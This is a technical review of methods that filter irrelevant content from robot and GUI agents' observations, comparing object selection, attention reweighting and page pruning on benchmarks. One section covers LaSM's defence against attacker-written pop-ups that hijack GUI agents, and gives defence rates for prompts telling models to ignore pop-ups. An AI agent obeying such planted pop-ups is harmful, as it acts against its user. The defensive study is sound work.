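*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) presents OBEYED-VLA, a system that removes everything from the robot's camera views except the objects the instruction involves. A segmentation model outlines every object, and the software numbers each one. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL then picks the numbers of the objects that match the instruction and finds the same objects in the view from a second camera on the robot's wrist. Finally, the system converts the selected regions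 into depth maps, which show shape and distance but not colour or texture.

The researchers trained policies on 2,000 demonstrations in which a real robot arm put a single object into a bin. They then added 1, 4 or 7 distractor objects and ran 100 attempts at each level. Without distractors, every policy succeeded at least 80% of the time. As distractors were added, the ordinary policies' success rates fell below 10%, while the filtered policies' rates stayed above 90% with one distractor and at around 80% with seven.

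In another test, the table held one object but the instruction named a different one, so the robot should not have picked up anything. The filtered policies got this right about 95% of the time, compared with about 40% for π0.5, the best ordinary policy, and 10% to 15% for the others.

The training data probably explains much of this gap. When every demonstration has only one object, a policy can succeed by grasping whatever is on the table, so training does little to teach it the objects' names. The experiment shows that a filter can make up for missing clutter in the training data, but not that a filter beats training with clutter.

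Vo and colleagues also tested parts of the system with π0:

| What the policy receives | Clutter, familiar objects | Instructions such as "the left object" | Clutter, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Selected objects in colour, cameras handled separately | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Selected objects in colour, cameras matched | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| Selected objects as depth, cameras matched | 85% | 73% | 78% |

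Selecting the objects produced most of the gain. Depth helped mainly with objects the policy had not handled in training.

The system struggles when objects touch or hide each other, because the segmentation model may merge the target with its neighbour. It also raises the computing time per decision from 0.15 to 0.78 seconds. With some parts running in parallel and the selection updated only when the scene changed, a whole attempt took 29.8 seconds, compared with 26.5 for plain π0.

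### Strengthening the target's influence

A filter can also leave the image intact and change how much each part affects the action. Zhou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAG*, compare the policy's response to the real image with its response to an image that doesn't contain the target:

v = v₀ + w × (v₁ − v₀)

Here v₁ is the movement the policy outputs for the real image, v₀ is the movement it outputs for the comparison image, and w sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a policy drifts 1 cm to the left in a certain kitchen, even when the table is empty, but moves 1 cm to the right when the target is in the image. With w = 1.5, the corrected movement is −1 + 1.5 × 2 = 2 cm to the right.

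On five tasks from VLABench that involve choosing among similar items, such as playing cards, the method raised π0.5's average success from 29.40% to 55.41%. The per-task figures in the main results don't average to 55.41%, but those in a separate comparison of training methods do. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, layout and other features of simulated tasks, success rose from 81.4% to 87.2%. When the instruction's wording was changed, success fell slightly, from 83.0% to 81.5%.

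For these results, the researchers used the same comparison image throughout each attempt, either the empty scene or plain black. When they instead made a new comparison image from each frame by erasing the target, success on long tasks fell from 97.0% to about 13%. They attribute the drop to small editing errors that changed from frame to frame.

The correction may not be the main source of the improvement. At w = 1, the formula returns the policy's ordinary prediction, yet the policy scored 97.05% on the standard LIBERO tasks, compared with 95.2% for the original π0.5 and 97.45% at the best setting in the same test. Zhou and colleagues had also erased the target from about 10% of the training images, and most of the small gain on LIBERO seems to come from that training.

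### Weights that change during the task

*DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives each patch of the image a relevance weight between 0 and 1, based on the instruction and the patch's appearance. The model multiplies each patch's representation by its weight. If the weight is below 0.3, the model weakens the patch again at every later layer, multiplying its representation by 1 − 0.5 × (1 − weight), which is 0.55 for a weight of 0.1. A training penalty pushes the average weight toward 0.4, since the model could otherwise mark everything as relevant.

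The weights change as the robot works. When the robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it, the weights are higher at first for the objects it has to find, and later for the area where the gripper meets its target.

DIVA raised the success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT from 96.6% to 98.0% on LIBERO and from 69.6% to 72.6% on LIBERO-Plus. On a real robot, it completed more of the 25 attempts than the original policy in every combination of task and condition. Unlike the filter that paints out distractors, DIVA needs training, so its weights may be wrong for instructions that differ from those it learned from.

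On LIBERO, success fell to 95.4% when the weights depended on the image alone, below the 96.5% of a comparison policy without DIVA. In another LIBERO test, Feng and colleagues varied the target for the average weight, moving the threshold with it. Success was 97.8% at a target of 0.6, and it dropped more when the filter suppressed too much (96.0% at 0.2) than when it suppressed too little (97.0% at 0.8).

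High scores on LIBERO don't require much attention to the instruction, however. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked π0.5's access to the instruction, and it still completed 70.5% of the tasks in one LIBERO collection and 71.5% in another, though only 10.5% in a third. The scene alone is often enough to determine the task, so a gain of one or two points on LIBERO is weak evidence that a filter selects the right content for each instruction.

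Shi and colleagues also found that hiding the background lowered the average success of every policy they tested. This fits the result with the carrot. Content that an instruction doesn't mention can still help a policy judge positions.

### Redirecting attention on a screen

*LaSM* (Yan and Zhang, 2025) changes how a GUI model processes a screenshot instead of editing the screenshot. It multiplies the weights in a range of the model's layers by 1.1. Yan and Zhang tested this on pop-ups written by an attacker, each with a cross to close the box and a button to confirm, and the change strengthened the model's attention to the cross.

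The researchers found the range by trial. For Qwen2-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, scaling layers 7 to 18 worked best. Scaling layers 21 to 26, where attention differed most between right and wrong answers, made the model worse.

The table shows how often the model closed the pop-up, averaged over six sizes and styles for each kind of text:

| Defence | Text unrelated to the request | Text related to the request |
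|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 15.8% |
| LaSM | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Prompt says to ignore pop-ups | 98.4% | 80.8% |
| Prompt says to close the page if nothing is useful | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| LaSM and the advice to close the page | 99.3% | 99.6% |

A sentence in the prompt worked better than LaSM alone, but combining the two worked best. On a second model, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, the advice to close the page alone brought both rates to about 99%.

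These scores don't measure whether an agent ignores irrelevant content, because only closing the pop-up counted as success. Some pop-ups were small and left the page usable, but clicking the correct button on the page still counted as a failure. LaSM also applies the same scaling for every instruction, so it could make a model more likely to close a box containing the coupon the user asked for.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. On Ma and colleagues' pop-up screens, a factor of 1.1 raised the rate of closing the box from 8.05% to 84.80%, but a factor of 1.3 lowered it to 2.37%. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers using those same screens, so the 84.80% is probably an overestimate. *LaSM* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR, reports a negligible effect on the model's general abilities.

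### Shortening pages and screenshots

Other filters for GUI agents delete parts of the page, mainly to save time and computation. The code of a single page can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long.

*FocusAgent* (2025) uses a language model to select the lines of the accessibility tree that the agent needs for its next step. *Prune4Web* (2025) filters the page for each sub-task, using a language model to choose keywords and a program to score the page's elements against them.

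Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, compared 11 ways of handling page code. On WorkArena, a collection of office tasks, an agent that received full pages took 65.7 seconds per step. The table shows how long some of the filters took to shorten one page:

| Filter | How it selects | Time per page |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned program | Rules optimized for the benchmark | 0.1 s |
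| Text retrieval | Similarity to the goal and earlier actions | 3.0 s |
| *Prune4Web* | Weighted keywords | 28.3 s |
| *FocusAgent* | A language model reads the page | 105.7 s |

*FocusAgent*'s filter alone took longer than a complete step without a filter. Enomoto and colleagues had adapted it from accessibility trees to full page code, which is much longer, so the original version is probably faster. The tuned program made the agent 2.2 times faster, at 30.2 seconds per step, but the agent kept only 84% of its original success rate.

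To find out what a filter must keep, the researchers took runs in which an agent had succeeded and removed parts of a page to find the smallest removal that made the agent fail. In 80% of the WorkArena cases, this was a single piece of information, such as one button's text. A filter can therefore delete almost all the irrelevant content and still make the agent fail by also deleting one item it needs.

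Filters that look for wording similar to the goal are prone to missing elements the agent needs. In one case, this happened because the element's text shared no words with the goal. Such a filter could also miss a "Continue" button when the agent has been told to buy the cheapest kettle.

This test measures whether a filter keeps what the agent needs, but not whether it removes what would mislead the agent. All the cases come from runs that succeeded with the full page, so the test can't show whether a filter would prevent failures caused by clutter.

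In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), pruning the accessibility tree with fixed rules mainly saved tokens on the WebArena benchmark. Its effect on success was small and varied between kinds of website. Most of the improvement in success came from letting the agent take 15 steps instead of 10.

Pruning a screenshot means dropping some of the patches that represent it. *Where and How to Prune* (2026) found that pruning before the image encoder lowered performance, and recommends pruning later, inside the language model. *TRACE* (2026) deals with agents that store processed screenshots and reuse them at later steps. These agents can't recover a dropped patch, even if a later step needs it, so *TRACE* ranks patches by the page's layout as well as the instruction, and keeps some from all parts of the screen.

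*FocusAgent*'s prompt does the opposite and tells the model to remove any line it is unsure about. In some of the paper's examples, this removes 96% to 99% of the tree. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that keeping doubtful content would be safer, at least when the agent has the extra time.

### Filters compared with learned invariance

Unlike an encoder trained for a single task, a filter can respond to a new instruction without retraining. Vo and colleagues' system could select objects its policy had never handled, because Qwen3-VL could already recognize them.

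LIBERO-Plus allows a rough comparison between DIVA and training on altered scenes. It provides its own version of OpenVLA-OFT, apparently trained on such scenes, which scored 79.6%, compared with 72.6% for DIVA and 69.6% for the original policy. Most of the difference between the LIBERO-Plus version and DIVA came from camera changes, where they scored 92.8% and 62.4%. When the layout of objects changed, their scores were close, at 77.6% and 76.3%. Removing irrelevant content does little to help a policy cope with a new viewpoint, because the relevant content looks different too.

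A filter, like the agent, can misjudge the relevance of content that relates to the user's request. Qwen2-VL-7B closed far fewer pop-ups when their text related to the request. A language model used as a filter could likewise keep an advertisement for steak when the user wants to order dinner. A filter also doesn't help when the agent must close a pop-up, because painting it out of the screenshot leaves it on the real page.

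### Could a filter supply training pairs?

A filter could also produce the matched pairs that invariance methods need, by removing the irrelevant content from ordinary screenshots. The agent would train on both versions and then run without the filter.

Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this idea in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*. They trained simulated robots mainly on recordings that didn't include the robots' actions. One network compares successive frames and summarizes the change between them as a short code. A second network uses the code and the current frame to predict the next frame. In a plain scene, the code comes to describe the robot's action. With a video playing in the background, it also describes the video, and the robots that learned from these codes almost always failed.

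The researchers then rendered every situation twice, with and without the background video. The networks still received the distracting frames, but were now trained to predict the clean version of the next frame. The codes became about as informative as those learned without distractors, and the robots' success rates recovered too.

Clean copies are rarely available outside a simulator, so Nikulin and colleagues replaced them with a vision-language model's representation of the distracting frame. In their best prompt, they told the model not to describe the background and to focus on the robot arm and the task object. With Molmo as the model, this raised success up to sixfold on Distracting MetaWorld, a set of ten robot-arm tasks with background videos. The robots needed Molmo only during training.

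The choice of model mattered a great deal, and the older InstructBLIP gave more useful representations than Gemma-3 or Pixtral. The researchers compared models and prompts using the robots' true actions, which a designer with only unlabelled video wouldn't have.

For a GUI agent, a filter could make a second copy of each screenshot, and a consistency loss could compare the agent's actions on the two copies under the same instruction. The designer could also check the copies before training, as Zhou and colleagues do for their erased training images. A vision-language model inspects each edited video. If it finds a problem, the software tries again up to three times and discards the video if the problem remains. Their software erases the target, but similar tools could erase distractors.

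A recorded demonstration provides another check, because it includes the correct click. If the filter has removed the button the user clicked, the software can discard the pair. This check would miss some mistakes, such as the filter removing the price list but leaving the button for the cheapest kettle. The agent could still click that button, but the screen would no longer show which kettle was cheapest.

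Enomoto and colleagues' approach could catch this error by running a capable agent on the filtered page to see whether it still succeeds. Their full search for the smallest harmful removal took 2,630 model calls to produce 59 cases on WorkArena, with an average input of 71,000 tokens per call. Checking a finished pair would take far fewer calls because it wouldn't require a search.

Any mistakes that passed these checks would affect the agent's training. If the filter regularly removed delivery charges, for example, the consistency loss would train the agent to ignore them. But the agent would still receive the full screen, so a reward for correct purchases could teach it to use the charges, which an agent given only the filtered screen would never see.
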